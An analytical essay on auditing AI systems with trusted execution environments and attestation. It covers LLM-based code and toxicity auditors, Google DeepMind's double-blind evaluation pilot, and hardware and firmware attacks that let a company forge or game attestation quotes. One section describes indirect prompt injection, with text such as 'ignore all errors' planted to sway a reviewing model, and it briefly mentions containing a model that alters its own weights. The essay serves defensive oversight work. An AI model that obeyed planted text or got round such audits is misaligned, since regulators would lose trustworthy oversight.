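The auditor can either run a small model inside the TEE (local mode) or send questions and file contents over the internet to a large commercial model (remote mode). All the experimental results come from the remote mode, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the model's analysis took place outside the auditor's TEE.

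In the remote mode, the quote covers the program that collected the files and requested a judgement from the model, but not the model itself. The provider could update the model between two audits, or route some requests to a cheaper one, and the measurement would stay the same. Proof-of-Guardrail has the same gap with Llama Guard 3. The enclave also doesn't hide data sent to the model from its provider. In Gloria Z's example, a user runs a personal assistant in an AWS Nitro enclave, but Anthropic can still see everything the assistant sends to the Claude API.

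*Agentic Witnessing* widens the gap by letting the owner of the files supply the account for the model, and so choose the model. This lets a company use its existing confidentiality agreement with the provider, but a company under audit could also choose the model most likely to give it a favorable verdict. The questioner should at least require the approved program to name a particular model and reject all others.

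The experiments are evidence about how well the model judges. They did not test attestation in practice, because Rowstron's processor did not support it and he emulated both the TEE and the quote.

The usual reason for the remote mode is that the best models would not fit in a TEE. That reason is weaker now that very large models run in confidential mode, as in the audit on Tinfoil's platform. An auditor could run a large open-weight model the same way and include the hash of its weights in the quote, so the regulator would know which model produced the verdict. An auditor could use a closed model this way only if the company selling it offered it in attested form.

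### What the company lets the auditor see

Even a perfect auditor can examine only the files it receives. In *Agentic Witnessing*, the code's owner makes the file list. The list proves that the files did not change during the audit, but it can't prove that they are the files the owner uses. A company could submit a clean copy of its code and run something else for its customers. The auditor would truthfully report that the copy contains no hidden data collection, even if the code customers use does.

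The owner also runs the search tool, so it could omit an awkward file from the results. Rowstron points out that the auditor can catch this if it later reads the file and notices that an earlier search should have found it. If the auditor never comes across the file, it won't notice the omission.

The chatbot company can more simply send most messages through the auditor and let the rest reach the chatbot directly. Each record the regulator receives is then genuine, but the regulator cannot tell from these records that other messages bypassed the auditor.

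The regulator could test whether the company diverts messages away from the auditor by posing as ordinary customers. If the company diverts a share *d* of its traffic at random, the chance that *n* test messages all go through the auditor is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With 10% diverted, 50 messages would have a 99.5% chance of exposing the company. With 1% diverted, the regulator would need about 300 messages for a 95% chance. The company must publish hashes of all its records before it learns which messages were tests, or it could run the auditor on those messages afterwards. It must also be unable to recognise the tests, which is harder to ensure if the regulator's messages all come from one office.

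This test wouldn't detect a company that diverts only a certain kind of message, such as those from one large client, unless the regulator happened to imitate those messages.

### Text meant to sway the auditor

The company can also tamper with the evidence. Language models read instructions and data as the same stream of text, so a source file comment such as "ignore all errors" may influence a model checking the file. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the chatbot's case, the company could configure it to end its replies with a statement, addressed to any reviewing model, that the reply is harmless.

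*Agentic Witnessing* relies on deterrence rather than trying to block such text, because the auditor has to read the files to do its job. The planted text has to be in the files before the audit starts, and when the auditor reads it, it becomes part of the transcript chain. The company then signs that chain, so even if the cheating succeeds, it leaves lasting evidence against the company.

Deterrence is limited because the company holds the evidence. It keeps the files and the transcript, and only it can decrypt the auditor's log. A questioner who sees "true" has no particular reason to be suspicious. A contract or law that let a court or human auditor open the transcripts of randomly chosen audits would make deterrence much more effective.

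The questioner may also ask whether the files contain any text that tries to influence the auditor. This is worth one of the 40 questions, but such text may already have influenced the model that answers. None of the audits of the 21 codebases included planted text, so their results don't show how often such text would succeed.

A prototype released in July 2026 for audits between parties who distrust each other runs an openly available language model in a TEE, so either party can rehearse an attack on its own copy of the model. Its designers propose approving several models in advance and choosing one at random when the audit runs, so that planted text has to work on all of them. They also propose letting each party put its own secret filter in front of the model, because the other party can't rehearse against a filter it hasn't seen.

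The random choice works only if the company can't control the source of randomness. It also helps less if the models share weaknesses, as models trained on similar data may. The secret filter reintroduces unreviewed code, so the designers would let it read the data but send out only a few bits. Both ideas are plausible, but no motivated attacker had tested the prototype when it came out.

### Signed plans, appeals and return visits

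Work on the same prototype distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that a promised activity takes place, from a negative commitment, which is proof that nothing else does. Attestation is well suited to positive commitments. For example, an AI company might promise to search its customers' stored conversations only for signs of weapons development. It encrypts the conversations with a key that exists only in the TEE, and the TEE runs only the agreed search. Customers can verify that this search ran as described, but they can't rule out that the company kept an unencrypted copy and searched it for something else.

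The prototype's first safeguard is a plan that both parties sign. It lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs, including the exact model and the wording of each prompt. In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. The program in the TEE checks that the company's question fits the plan, classifies the messages, and releases only the totals.

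A signed plan determines what will happen inside the TEE. It also makes the settings discussed earlier explicit, since changing a threshold or prompt would require a new signature. But both parties still have to predict how a prompt will behave on data that one of them can't see, which is difficult even for professional prompt writers.

If the auditor wrongly flags something, the party concerned can appeal by presenting evidence, which the TEE assesses under rules that both sides have signed. The party might correct a typing error that caused the misclassification and have the check run again, or ask a second question to show that what looks like a politician's name is the name of an internal product. The designers argue that because appeals can clear up false alarms, an auditor can reasonably flag more in order to miss less.

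That argument has some force for a guardrail as poor as the one in the table above, where most flags in ordinary traffic would be wrong. However, nobody appeals against a verdict of "safe". A company whose abusive message scored 0.12 has no reason to challenge the score, so the regulator never learns of the message. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of such misses but doesn't show how many remain. A company might also use the first kind of appeal to look for a small edit that clears a correctly flagged message. The rules need to limit which edits count as corrections and how often a party may appeal.

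For the negative commitment, the design relies on a human auditor from an independent organisation. The auditor gets access to a company's data and part of its code, decides which questions matter, and turns them into automatic checks in the TEE. Such a check might report a single bit each week. The auditor returns from time to time to confirm that the checks are still connected to the systems the company actually uses, and to look for activities that need new checks.

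This division of labour seems right. An automated check can run every day without showing anyone the data, while a person who can walk around and ask questions is better able to notice a second database. But the assurance that the company is doing nothing else depends on how much access the human auditor has and how often they visit. Between visits, the company could disconnect its real traffic from the check and give it harmless data instead.

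### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an audit that kept the test questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare ordinary safety testing to an exam that a student has seen beforehand. If a developer learns the questions, they may end up in the model's training data and raise its score without making it safer. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence from one study that such leaks affected about half of 31 models. *Attestable Audits* had already tested openly available models in this double-blind way, while the pilot tested a company's secret model.

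Another concern is the evaluator's independence. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluator's results if the company being evaluated can watch the evaluator work.

Five organisations took part:

| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the software that runs it, and the cloud server |
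| MLCommons, an industry consortium | Unused prompts from its AILuminate safety test |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Encrypted MLCommons' prompts, decrypted the model's responses and judged them |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts, for a second evaluation |
| OpenMined, a non-profit organisation | PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange |

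No model had ever processed AILuminate's prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singaporean prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

The model ran on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, each side checks a quote before it uploads anything, as in *Attestable Audits*. The TEE runs code only after both sides have approved it. Each side may also want to hide parts of its code, so PySyft's makers offer a tool that checks the hidden parts. It lets them call only functions from an approved list, such as a machine-learning library's basic arithmetic, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

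The technical report lists several ways the pilot fell short of this design. Gemini depends on proprietary Google code that the team could not replace with approved functions, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders can't rebuild the server's operating system and get an identical result, because each build includes private signing keys. A Google service also both signs and verifies the attestation report.

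The report says a TEE protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. Here the cloud provider also owned the model. Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the test prompts, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says much the same of Google DeepMind. More accurately, Google could not see them without subverting its own systems. That is still a large improvement on sending the prompts through Google's ordinary interface, where they could end up in a training set by accident, but it offers less protection against a deliberate decision by the company. Running the test on another company's cloud, with a verifier that AVERI controls, would provide much of the missing protection.

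Even when the approved list works as intended and stops hidden code from leaking the prompts, it doesn't show that the code runs the model as customers experience it. Code made entirely of permitted functions could still apply an extra filter during the test. There is no sign that Google did this, but the evaluators couldn't rule it out. They could reduce the doubt by publishing the hash of the tested model and its software and having Google's public service attest to the same hash, as *Attestable Audits* proposes.

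The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot shows only that such a test is possible. An earlier trial, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024, used only GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a public dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort, and computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle.

They also speculate that attestation could help contain very capable models. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A launch measurement can't do this, because it stays fixed while the model runs. Detecting the change and halting the machine would require separate monitoring software.

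Secret questions make a high score harder to fake, but the score can still mislead if the prompts are too easy or cover the wrong dangers. A model that refuses a single direct request for a weapon recipe may comply after 20 polite follow-up messages, or when asked in a language the test doesn't include. The Singaporean institute wrote its own prompts, which suggests that it didn't expect a general test to cover local harms. The score also depends on the people who judge the responses, and a TEE can't show whether two of AVERI's staff would have reached the same verdict.

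Secrecy even makes some of these faults harder to find. Researchers have often found wrong answers and ambiguous questions in public tests by reading them. But MLCommons kept its prompts from most members of the working groups that defined the test's hazards, so very few people can object to a bad one. If it published each batch of prompts after retiring it, outsiders could judge their quality without spoiling the next test.

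## What can a compromised host still do?

The chatbot company often has the strongest motive to cheat in an audit, and it often runs the host. It can install any software it likes on the servers, delay their updates and, if it owns them, physically open them. How much a quote still proves depends on which of these the company can do.

| What the company controls | What a valid quote still proves |
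|---|---|
| The host's software | Which program the TEE loaded, but not how the company used it |
| The host's software, on a machine with flawed firmware | Possibly nothing, until the maker fixes the flaw and the verifier insists on the fix |
| The hardware | Possibly nothing, even with the latest firmware |

### Control of the host's software

Chip makers designed attestation to withstand an attacker who has full control of the operating system and the hypervisor. If the firmware and hardware are sound, the company can't secretly replace the toxicity auditor or edit its memory. But the company still controls the auditor's power, storage, network and processor time, so it can stop the auditor whenever it chooses. Lucid tells its customers that a TEE doesn't protect against this kind of denial of service.

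| What the company can do | Defence | Limit of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the auditor or slow it down | Block every message that has no score | The company can blame an outage |
| Withhold bad results | Number the records and require the company to publish them in a log | A gap shows that a record is missing, not what was in it |
| Repeat an audit and show the best run | Commit to a run number before the audit starts | The company can say that a run crashed |
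| Restore an old copy of the auditor's data | Keep a counter that only goes up | Whoever holds the counter may be able to reset it |
| Forward a challenge to a genuine TEE elsewhere | Put the auditor's key in the quote | The key doesn't show where the TEE is |

The simplest attack is to slow the auditor down. If the gateway lets a message through when an auditor fails to answer in time, the company can disable the check by denying the auditor processor time. A gateway that blocks such messages gives the company a reason to keep the auditor running, because its customers will complain if the chatbot stops answering.

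Numbered records make deletions visible. If records 411 and 413 appear in the public log without 412, the regulator knows one is missing. The newest records leave no gap when they disappear, so the company also has to publish each record by a deadline. A disk failure looks the same as a deliberate deletion, so the rules have to set how many gaps the regulator will tolerate.

### Showing the best of 20 runs

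Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a bad system 10% of the time. If the company runs the audit 20 times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The company can delete the failures and show the regulator the pass, which comes with a genuine quote and the correct measurement.

A pass picked as the best of many runs is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the auditor passes a good system 95% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. With a single run, a pass is 9.5 times as likely from a good system as from a bad one. If the company runs the auditor 20 times and shows only the best result, a good system is almost certain to produce a pass and a bad one has an 88% chance, so a pass is only about 1.1 times as likely from a good system.

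The calculation assumes that the auditor's mistakes vary from run to run. If the 10% error rate instead means that the auditor passes the same one in ten bad systems every time, the company gains nothing by repeating the audit. Auditors built on language models probably fall somewhere in between. Rowstron's auditor for private code changed 29% of its answers when it examined the same code twice.

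To stop the company from repeating an audit and submitting only the best result, the regulator can issue a run number and a nonce before each audit and accept one result for each number. The auditor includes both in its attestation quote. The company could still cut the power when a run seems to be going badly and report a crash. If a bad system has a 10% chance of passing each run and the rules allow three restarts, its chance of passing at least once in four runs is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. It is safer to count an unfinished run as a failure unless the company can show what went wrong.

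The auditor can also encrypt its verdict so that only the regulator can read it. The company then doesn't know which results to discard, and discarding them at random doesn't help. Every verdict must have the same length and take the same time to produce, or the company might guess the result. But encryption doesn't stop the company from rehearsing on a private copy of a public auditor.

### Restored data and forwarded challenges

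An auditor that has to remember something between restarts usually stores it on the host's disk. Encryption stops the company from reading or editing the data, but the company can save a copy and put it back later, which is called a rollback attack. Suppose the auditor allows two appeals against each finding and stores the number already used. The company can appeal twice, restore the disk from before the first appeal, and get two more appeals, because the old copy is genuine and still decrypts correctly.

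A counter that can only increase prevents rollback, because the auditor can detect when its data is older than the counter. Some computers have such a counter in a chip, but the company has physical possession of that chip. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* described how researchers at the Technical University of Berlin defeated the counters that limit PIN guesses on many PCs. With physical access, they could reset a counter or fake an increase. Trying every six-digit PIN then took 20 days instead of 19 years. The researchers attacked PCs, not servers, but their result is a good reason to keep an audit's counter outside the company's possession.

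The regulator or a group of independent organisations could hold the counter. The auditor would have to request the next number and refuse to continue without a reply. The company could block the connection, but that would only stop the auditor. An outside counter would also reveal when a company starts two auditors from the same saved data, because only one of them could get the next number.

A relay attack, in which the host forwards the regulator's challenge to another machine, requires no tampering with the auditor. The company keeps a genuine auditor on a spare server and sends the regulator's nonce there, while an altered program handles the real traffic. The regulator receives a fresh, correct quote from the spare server. The regulator can detect this if the quote contains the key that signs the claims, since the altered program doesn't have that key.

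Relay is harder to prevent when the regulator or a user wants a private connection to the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds an attestation quote to the encryption that protects ordinary websites. An attacker can make a client verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

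This is a serious problem for users who send private messages. It matters less to a regulator who checks signed scores, because the compromised machine would still need the auditor's key to sign a false score of 0.12.

### Flawed firmware

A flaw in the chip's firmware can let the company defeat both the measurement and the memory protection with software alone.

A team at ETH Zurich published an attack of this kind on AMD's SEV-SNP in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), plus a device such as a graphics card. The team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and the processor signed quotes describing the harmless one. In a separate test, they turned on debugging in a virtual machine that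 prohibited it, then read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts.

*Mior* (2026), the team's summary, calls the attack software-only. AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this kind of attack. A chatbot company with a vulnerable server could run a program that always returns 0.12 and still get a properly signed quote for the genuine auditor. Of the verifier's five checks, only the one for a minimum firmware version could detect the substitution.

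The researchers tested one recent processor and think two older generations may also be vulnerable. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12, but it planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December. More fixes may be needed, because two earlier attacks by some of the same researchers corrupted the same protective table in other ways.

*SKYFALL* describes how host software can read data from inside AMD processors. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine, although they had modified the machine to make the key easier to capture. An auditor's signing key would be an obvious target.

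### How an update changes the accepted versions

Intel calls its process for repairing such flaws TCB recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* sets out what the company, its customers and verifiers have to do:

1. Intel discloses the flaw, releases the fixed component and publishes new verification data, which lists the versions it now considers current.
2. The server's operator installs the fix. Depending on the component, this may require a restart or a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer.
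3. The server's new quotes report the fixed version, and Intel issues a matching certificate.
4. Verifiers that use the new data accept these quotes as up to date and mark quotes from unfixed machines as out of date.

The fourth step can come a year late. Intel offers the new data immediately to verifiers that request the "early" version, but those that request "standard" or don't specify a version get it 12 months later. Intel disclosed its latest group of TDX flaws on February 10, 2026, and the standard data won't reflect them until February 10, 2027. Until then, a verifier with default settings can accept a machine with those flaws as fully up to date.

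Such a long delay makes little sense for an audit, because the operator of an unpatched server may have a reason to exploit the flaw. A regulator should request the early data and set a short deadline for updates.

An update doesn't invalidate the signatures on old quotes. A quote from January still records January's firmware, so a verifier with newer data may mark it as out of date even though it accepted the same quote in January. The regulator then has to judge whether anyone could have exploited the flaw at that time. Probably only a few people knew how before the flaw was disclosed. After disclosure, the company could keep an unpatched server and use it to produce quotes that appear to date from January.

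An old attestation quote remains fairly good evidence if an outsider recorded it before the disclosure, but is much weaker if it first appeared later. The regulator should save the quote along with the verification data from the day of the audit. For an important result, repeating the audit on a repaired machine is better than arguing about the old audit.

### When an update doesn't help

AMD designed its signing keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip has a secret seed, from which it derives a chain of values. In simplified form, each firmware version *v* gets its own value *S*, and

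*S*(*v* − 1) = H(*S*(*v*))

Firmware version 7 can hash its value to get the value for version 6, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to get the value for version 8. An attacker who breaks version 7 can therefore sign quotes for version 7 and earlier, but a verifier that requires version 8 will reject them.

The scheme fails if someone gets the seed at the top of the chain. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor, which required control of the host but no physical access. With the seed, they could sign valid quotes for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw.

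AMD replied that it didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But the chain of keys exists to protect customers after someone breaks old firmware, so the reply isn't reassuring. A regulator can no longer rely on the firmware version in a Milan quote if the audited company has ever controlled the machine. The cautious policy is to refuse Milan processors for audits.

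### Physical access

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack that affects the latest Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its software. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the attack, which used equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable set-up. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every available update and Intel's highest trust status.

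With a stolen attestation key, the company can write and sign a quote on a laptop, without a TEE. The quote can include the approved measurement, current firmware, debugging off and the regulator's fresh nonce. It passes all five checks unless Intel has learned of the theft and revoked the key.

The regulator can rely on a quote to identify the code only if nothing but a genuine TEE could have signed it. Once somebody else has the key, the signature shows only that a keyholder wrote the quote. If the regulator accepts any genuine Intel chip, the company doesn't need the key from the auditor's server. It can extract one from a single second-hand server and use it to sign quotes for programs on all its other machines. The reviewers of WhatsApp's system raised the same concern about accepting any genuine AMD chip.

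A leak of this kind can compromise the audit's results as well as privacy, because an attacker who reads the secret key behind an attestation can forge one. On AMD's newest processors, the researchers took a signing key from an ordinary program inside a protected virtual machine, not the key that signs quotes. Stealing an auditor's signing key this way could be just as bad for an audit, because the company would have an accurate quote for the genuine auditor and could sign any score it liked with the auditor's key.

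The problem extends to GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the main processor's TEE, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads with no TEE protection. Matching the nonces in the main processor's and GPU's quotes, as Spina and colleagues recommend, wouldn't stop this attack, because whoever forges the main processor's quote can send the right nonce to a GPU elsewhere.

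### DDRop

A second physical attack, disclosed in September 2026, doesn't require a stolen key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which uses a device the researchers built from $159 of parts. The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once to install the device, which takes minutes, and can then do everything else remotely.

In the DDRop attack on Intel TDX, researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with a trusted machine's. Intel's firmware then produced a valid attestation quote containing the false measurement. Revoking stolen keys doesn't prevent this, because the quote was signed on a real machine with the real key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack with such a device to break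 the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, and that earlier ones had only read data.

The attack works because the processor can't detect whether encrypted memory is current. An old value still decrypts correctly, like the restored disk in the appeals example. Intel offers a stronger memory mode, which prevented some of the researchers' results, including reading another virtual machine's memory, but didn't stop them from forging the measurement. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's processors.

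### The makers' positions

Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products are still not meant to withstand attacks of this type. In a notice about two earlier attacks, Intel states that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no integrity protection against someone with physical access, and it advises relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as that hardware is in use.

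SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged the DDRop findings and again excluded attacks that need physical access.

Intel and AMD exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models. This is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because such an attacker would have to get past the provider's guards. It is a poor fit for an audit of a company that runs its own servers, because that company always has physical access and is the potential attacker the regulator is most worried about.

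Intel and AMD changed their plans slightly in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next server generation and promises better attestation for TDX, without giving dates. Intel doesn't cite security as a reason. AMD announced chips with a built-in sensor layer that detects tampering and stops the chip from starting, but TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* notes that samples won't arrive until the second half of 2027 and that AMD doesn't call the chips tamper-proof. The chips belong to AMD's Versal line for industrial and defence systems, not to the EPYC server processors that provide SEV-SNP.

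### Trusted data centres

Without a hardware fix, the regulator can try to keep the company away from the machine. The most practical way is to require that the auditor run in the data centre of a business with no stake in the result.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a cloud provider that attacked its own customers' machines would risk far more in lost reputation and revenue than it could gain.

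Both arguments are fairly convincing when a chatbot company rents servers from a large provider. They fail if the provider is the company under audit, as in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot. They are weaker if a government can order the provider to cooperate in secret, though such an order would more likely threaten the privacy of users' messages than the accuracy of a toxicity score.

### Proof of a machine's location

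An ordinary quote doesn't show where a machine is. Rezabek and colleagues point out that attestation certifies what code is running but gives no evidence of the processor's surroundings. Lucid still tells customers that with a TEE, "Hardware proves execution location". No field in an Intel or AMD quote supports that claim. The Ritual developer explains in the essay that anyone can download the firmware Google uses for its protected virtual machines and run it at home on an Intel TDX machine, which will then produce a quote that looks like one from Google's cloud.

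Rezabek and colleagues propose supplying the missing evidence with a second signature. Many servers contain a physical TPM chip, and the cloud provider can certify the key inside it. When the auditor's virtual machine starts, the TDX registers and a virtual TPM linked to that chip both record the startup. The verifier checks Intel's signature on the first record and the cloud provider's on the second, which a server in the company's basement can't supply. It then confirms that the two records match.

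The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. The method doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the extendable registers the method needs. If someone breaks the link between the two records, the regulator still has the ordinary quote and is no worse off than before.

Intel has proposed a simpler kind of evidence, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The verifier checks that the statement and the quote identify the same machine. A regulator could use this to check whether the auditor's server belongs to a cloud provider or to the chatbot company.

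The statement identifies the server's owner, but it can't show where the server is or whether anyone has opened the case. It can also go out of date, because Intel's software makes these statements valid for five years by default and the format has no built-in way to withdraw one. If the provider sold the server after a month, the statement could still list the provider as the owner for nearly five years. The draft recommends shorter periods for this reason.

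The regulator could instead keep a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only chips known to be in secure places. An alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, has begun to do this, using human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a given machine. According to the essay, such checks probably can't keep up with a large network that thousands of machines may join. But an audit of one company might need only a few dozen servers, which inspectors could examine, seal and list.

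Inspection has to continue after the first visit, since DDRop takes only minutes to install. The seals and cameras would have to reveal a brief intrusion, and someone would have to check them.

Many of the blockchain networks affected by these attacks had admitted anyone who could present a valid quote. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had further admission checks or added them, which is some evidence about what works in practice.

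### AWS as the root of trust

AWS Nitro Enclaves avoid the location problem in a different way. Only AWS can sign a Nitro quote, so a valid one also shows that AWS vouches for the machine. The regulator needs to check only one chain of signatures, and a chatbot company that rents the server can't reach the hardware to attack it.

The drawback of Nitro is that the cloud operator, AWS, is itself the root of trust. According to the essay, Nitro lacks the kind of hardware memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide and offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. AWS could also sign a false quote, and customers would have no chip maker's signature to check it against. Lucid's assurance that even the cloud provider can't read a TEE's memory is therefore misleading for customers who use Nitro.

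For the chatbot company's audit, Nitro may still be a better choice than an Intel server in the company's own building, because AWS has little reason to falsify one customer's toxicity scores.

### Several makers' hardware at once

The regulator can rely less on any one maker by having the same audit run on Intel, AMD and AWS systems and comparing the results. A company that wants to fake a score then has to defeat all three. If each system has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

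Adding systems makes the prompts more likely to leak, because each system has to hold them and one compromised system is enough to expose them. If each of three systems independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This approach suits an audit of an open model with public questions much better than one that reads users' private messages.

The 0.1% also assumes that the three systems fail independently. If the chatbot company owns the Intel and AMD servers, one technician could attack both with TEE.fail, which affects both makers' processors. The machines should therefore have different operators as well as different chips, and preferably the company should control none of them.

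Results may also differ between systems that nobody has tampered with. A small classifier with fixed weights should give nearly the same score on any hardware, and the regulator can allow for rounding. A language model can give a different verdict on different hardware because tiny numerical differences sometimes change which words it generates. The regulator has to decide before the audit how large a difference counts as a warning. Otherwise, the company can explain away a forged result as ordinary variation.

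## What does a TEE_ATTESTATION_FAILED error tell the recipient?

When Lucid's gateway sends the toxicity auditor a prompt to score, it may receive an error instead of a claim. `TEE_ATTESTATION_FAILED` is one of six standard error codes that Lucid lists for auditors. Its full definition is "TEE verification failed", and Lucid marks it as not retryable, unlike timeouts, overloads and internal errors.

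The specification's header lists version 2.0.0, from February 2026. Its changelog also lists version 2.1.0, from the same month, which didn't change the error codes. Lucid doesn't seem to have published a newer version.

The definition doesn't specify which TEE failed, who ran the check, or when. The TEE could be the auditor's own or one the auditor depends on, such as a GPU. Auditors have to provide attestation evidence when they register with the gateway, but this error can arrive in reply to a much later request for claims. The failed check could therefore be recent or date from the auditor's launch weeks earlier.

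The error has no signature or attestation quote, so outsiders can't check it as they can check the signature behind a pass. A fake auditor can send it as easily as a genuine one, and so can the host if it can alter messages between the auditor and the gateway.

Monitoring software can easily miss this error, too. Lucid tells developers to return errors, along with an empty list of claims, in a response with HTTP status 200, which normally means success. A dashboard that counts failed HTTP requests would show the toxicity auditor as healthy even if it returned this error for every prompt.

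### What can cause the error

A TEE_ATTESTATION_FAILED error could mean that one of the checks on the quote failed or that the checks could not be completed. The table lists the main possible causes.

| Cause | What it suggests | Could a new quote help? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement doesn't match | An unregistered update, a wrong setting or altered software | Only after a restart from the approved image | The auditor's developer, who knows which versions are genuine |
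| Invalid signature | Damaged data, a forged quote or a software fault | Yes, if the data was damaged | The company, then the chip maker if it happens again |
| Invalid certificate chain | An old root certificate at the verifier, or a key the maker never certified | Not until the verifier has the right certificates | The verifier |
| Outdated firmware | A late update, possibly with a flaw that the company could exploit | Only after the update | Whoever runs the server |
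| Expired quote or certificate | Poor housekeeping, or an old quote that hides a change | Yes, with current certificates | The company |
| Wrong nonce | Mixed-up requests, or a quote from an earlier session | Yes, in reply to a new nonce | The verifier, by sending a new challenge |
| Certificate service unreachable | An outage, a firewall or a deliberate block | No, the verifier has to repeat the check | Whoever runs the verifier's network |

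Lucid has published two tables of attestation errors, and they give different causes for the most serious error, a measurement mismatch. Lucid's *Troubleshooting* gives the cause as "Code tampered" and advises customers to redeploy from a verified image. Lucid's guide to independent verification gives the cause as "Different software version" and advises them to check the expected value. Either explanation can be right. The customer has to find out which program produced the unexpected measurement, and neither table explains how.

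Intel gives similar advice for its edge-computing platform. An attestation there may fail because a component was updated or the system's list of parts changed, and the customer can either restore the old component or update the list. Updating the list is sensible in a company's own warehouse. In an audit, it would let the company clear a mismatch by approving whatever is on the machine, so the auditor's developer or the regulator should decide whether to update the list.

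The "not retryable" label doesn't fit all of these causes. Lucid's own remedy for an expired certificate is to request a fresh attestation, and a network failure may clear up by itself. The label makes sense if it means only that sending the same prompt again won't help. A gateway that treats the error as a permanent failure of the auditor would drop the auditor after a one-second outage.

Unlimited retries would also be a mistake. If the company controls the network, it can send the first attempt to an altered machine and the second to a genuine one. The gateway should record every failed attempt, even when a later one succeeds.

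### How other services report failures

NVIDIA gives its customers far more detail. Its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists 38 error codes for its attestation service, including separate ones for a wrong nonce, an invalid signature, an expired certificate, a revoked certificate and a failure to download reference values. A customer who sees that the download failed knows the service never finished checking the GPU. NVIDIA's *Return Codes* also distinguishes an unfinished check from a failed one for its software library, with one code for a fault at the server that reports revoked certificates and another for an attestation whose overall result was false.

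Even a detailed error code can fail to identify the cause. According to NVIDIA, a measurement mismatch may come from incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. The customer should reset the GPU, reload its driver and try again. If the mismatch remains, NVIDIA advises the customer to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. The owner may be the company under audit, so the regulator should also receive the report.

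Microsoft's attestation service for its Azure cloud returns failures with HTTP status 400, which ordinary monitoring software recognises as an error. It returns `PolicyEvaluationError` when the contents of a quote break the customer's rules, and `InvalidParameter` when the service can't accept the quote. `InvalidParameter` covers several problems, including an error in the supporting certificates and a machine that falls below Azure's minimum standard, and only the accompanying text shows which one occurred.

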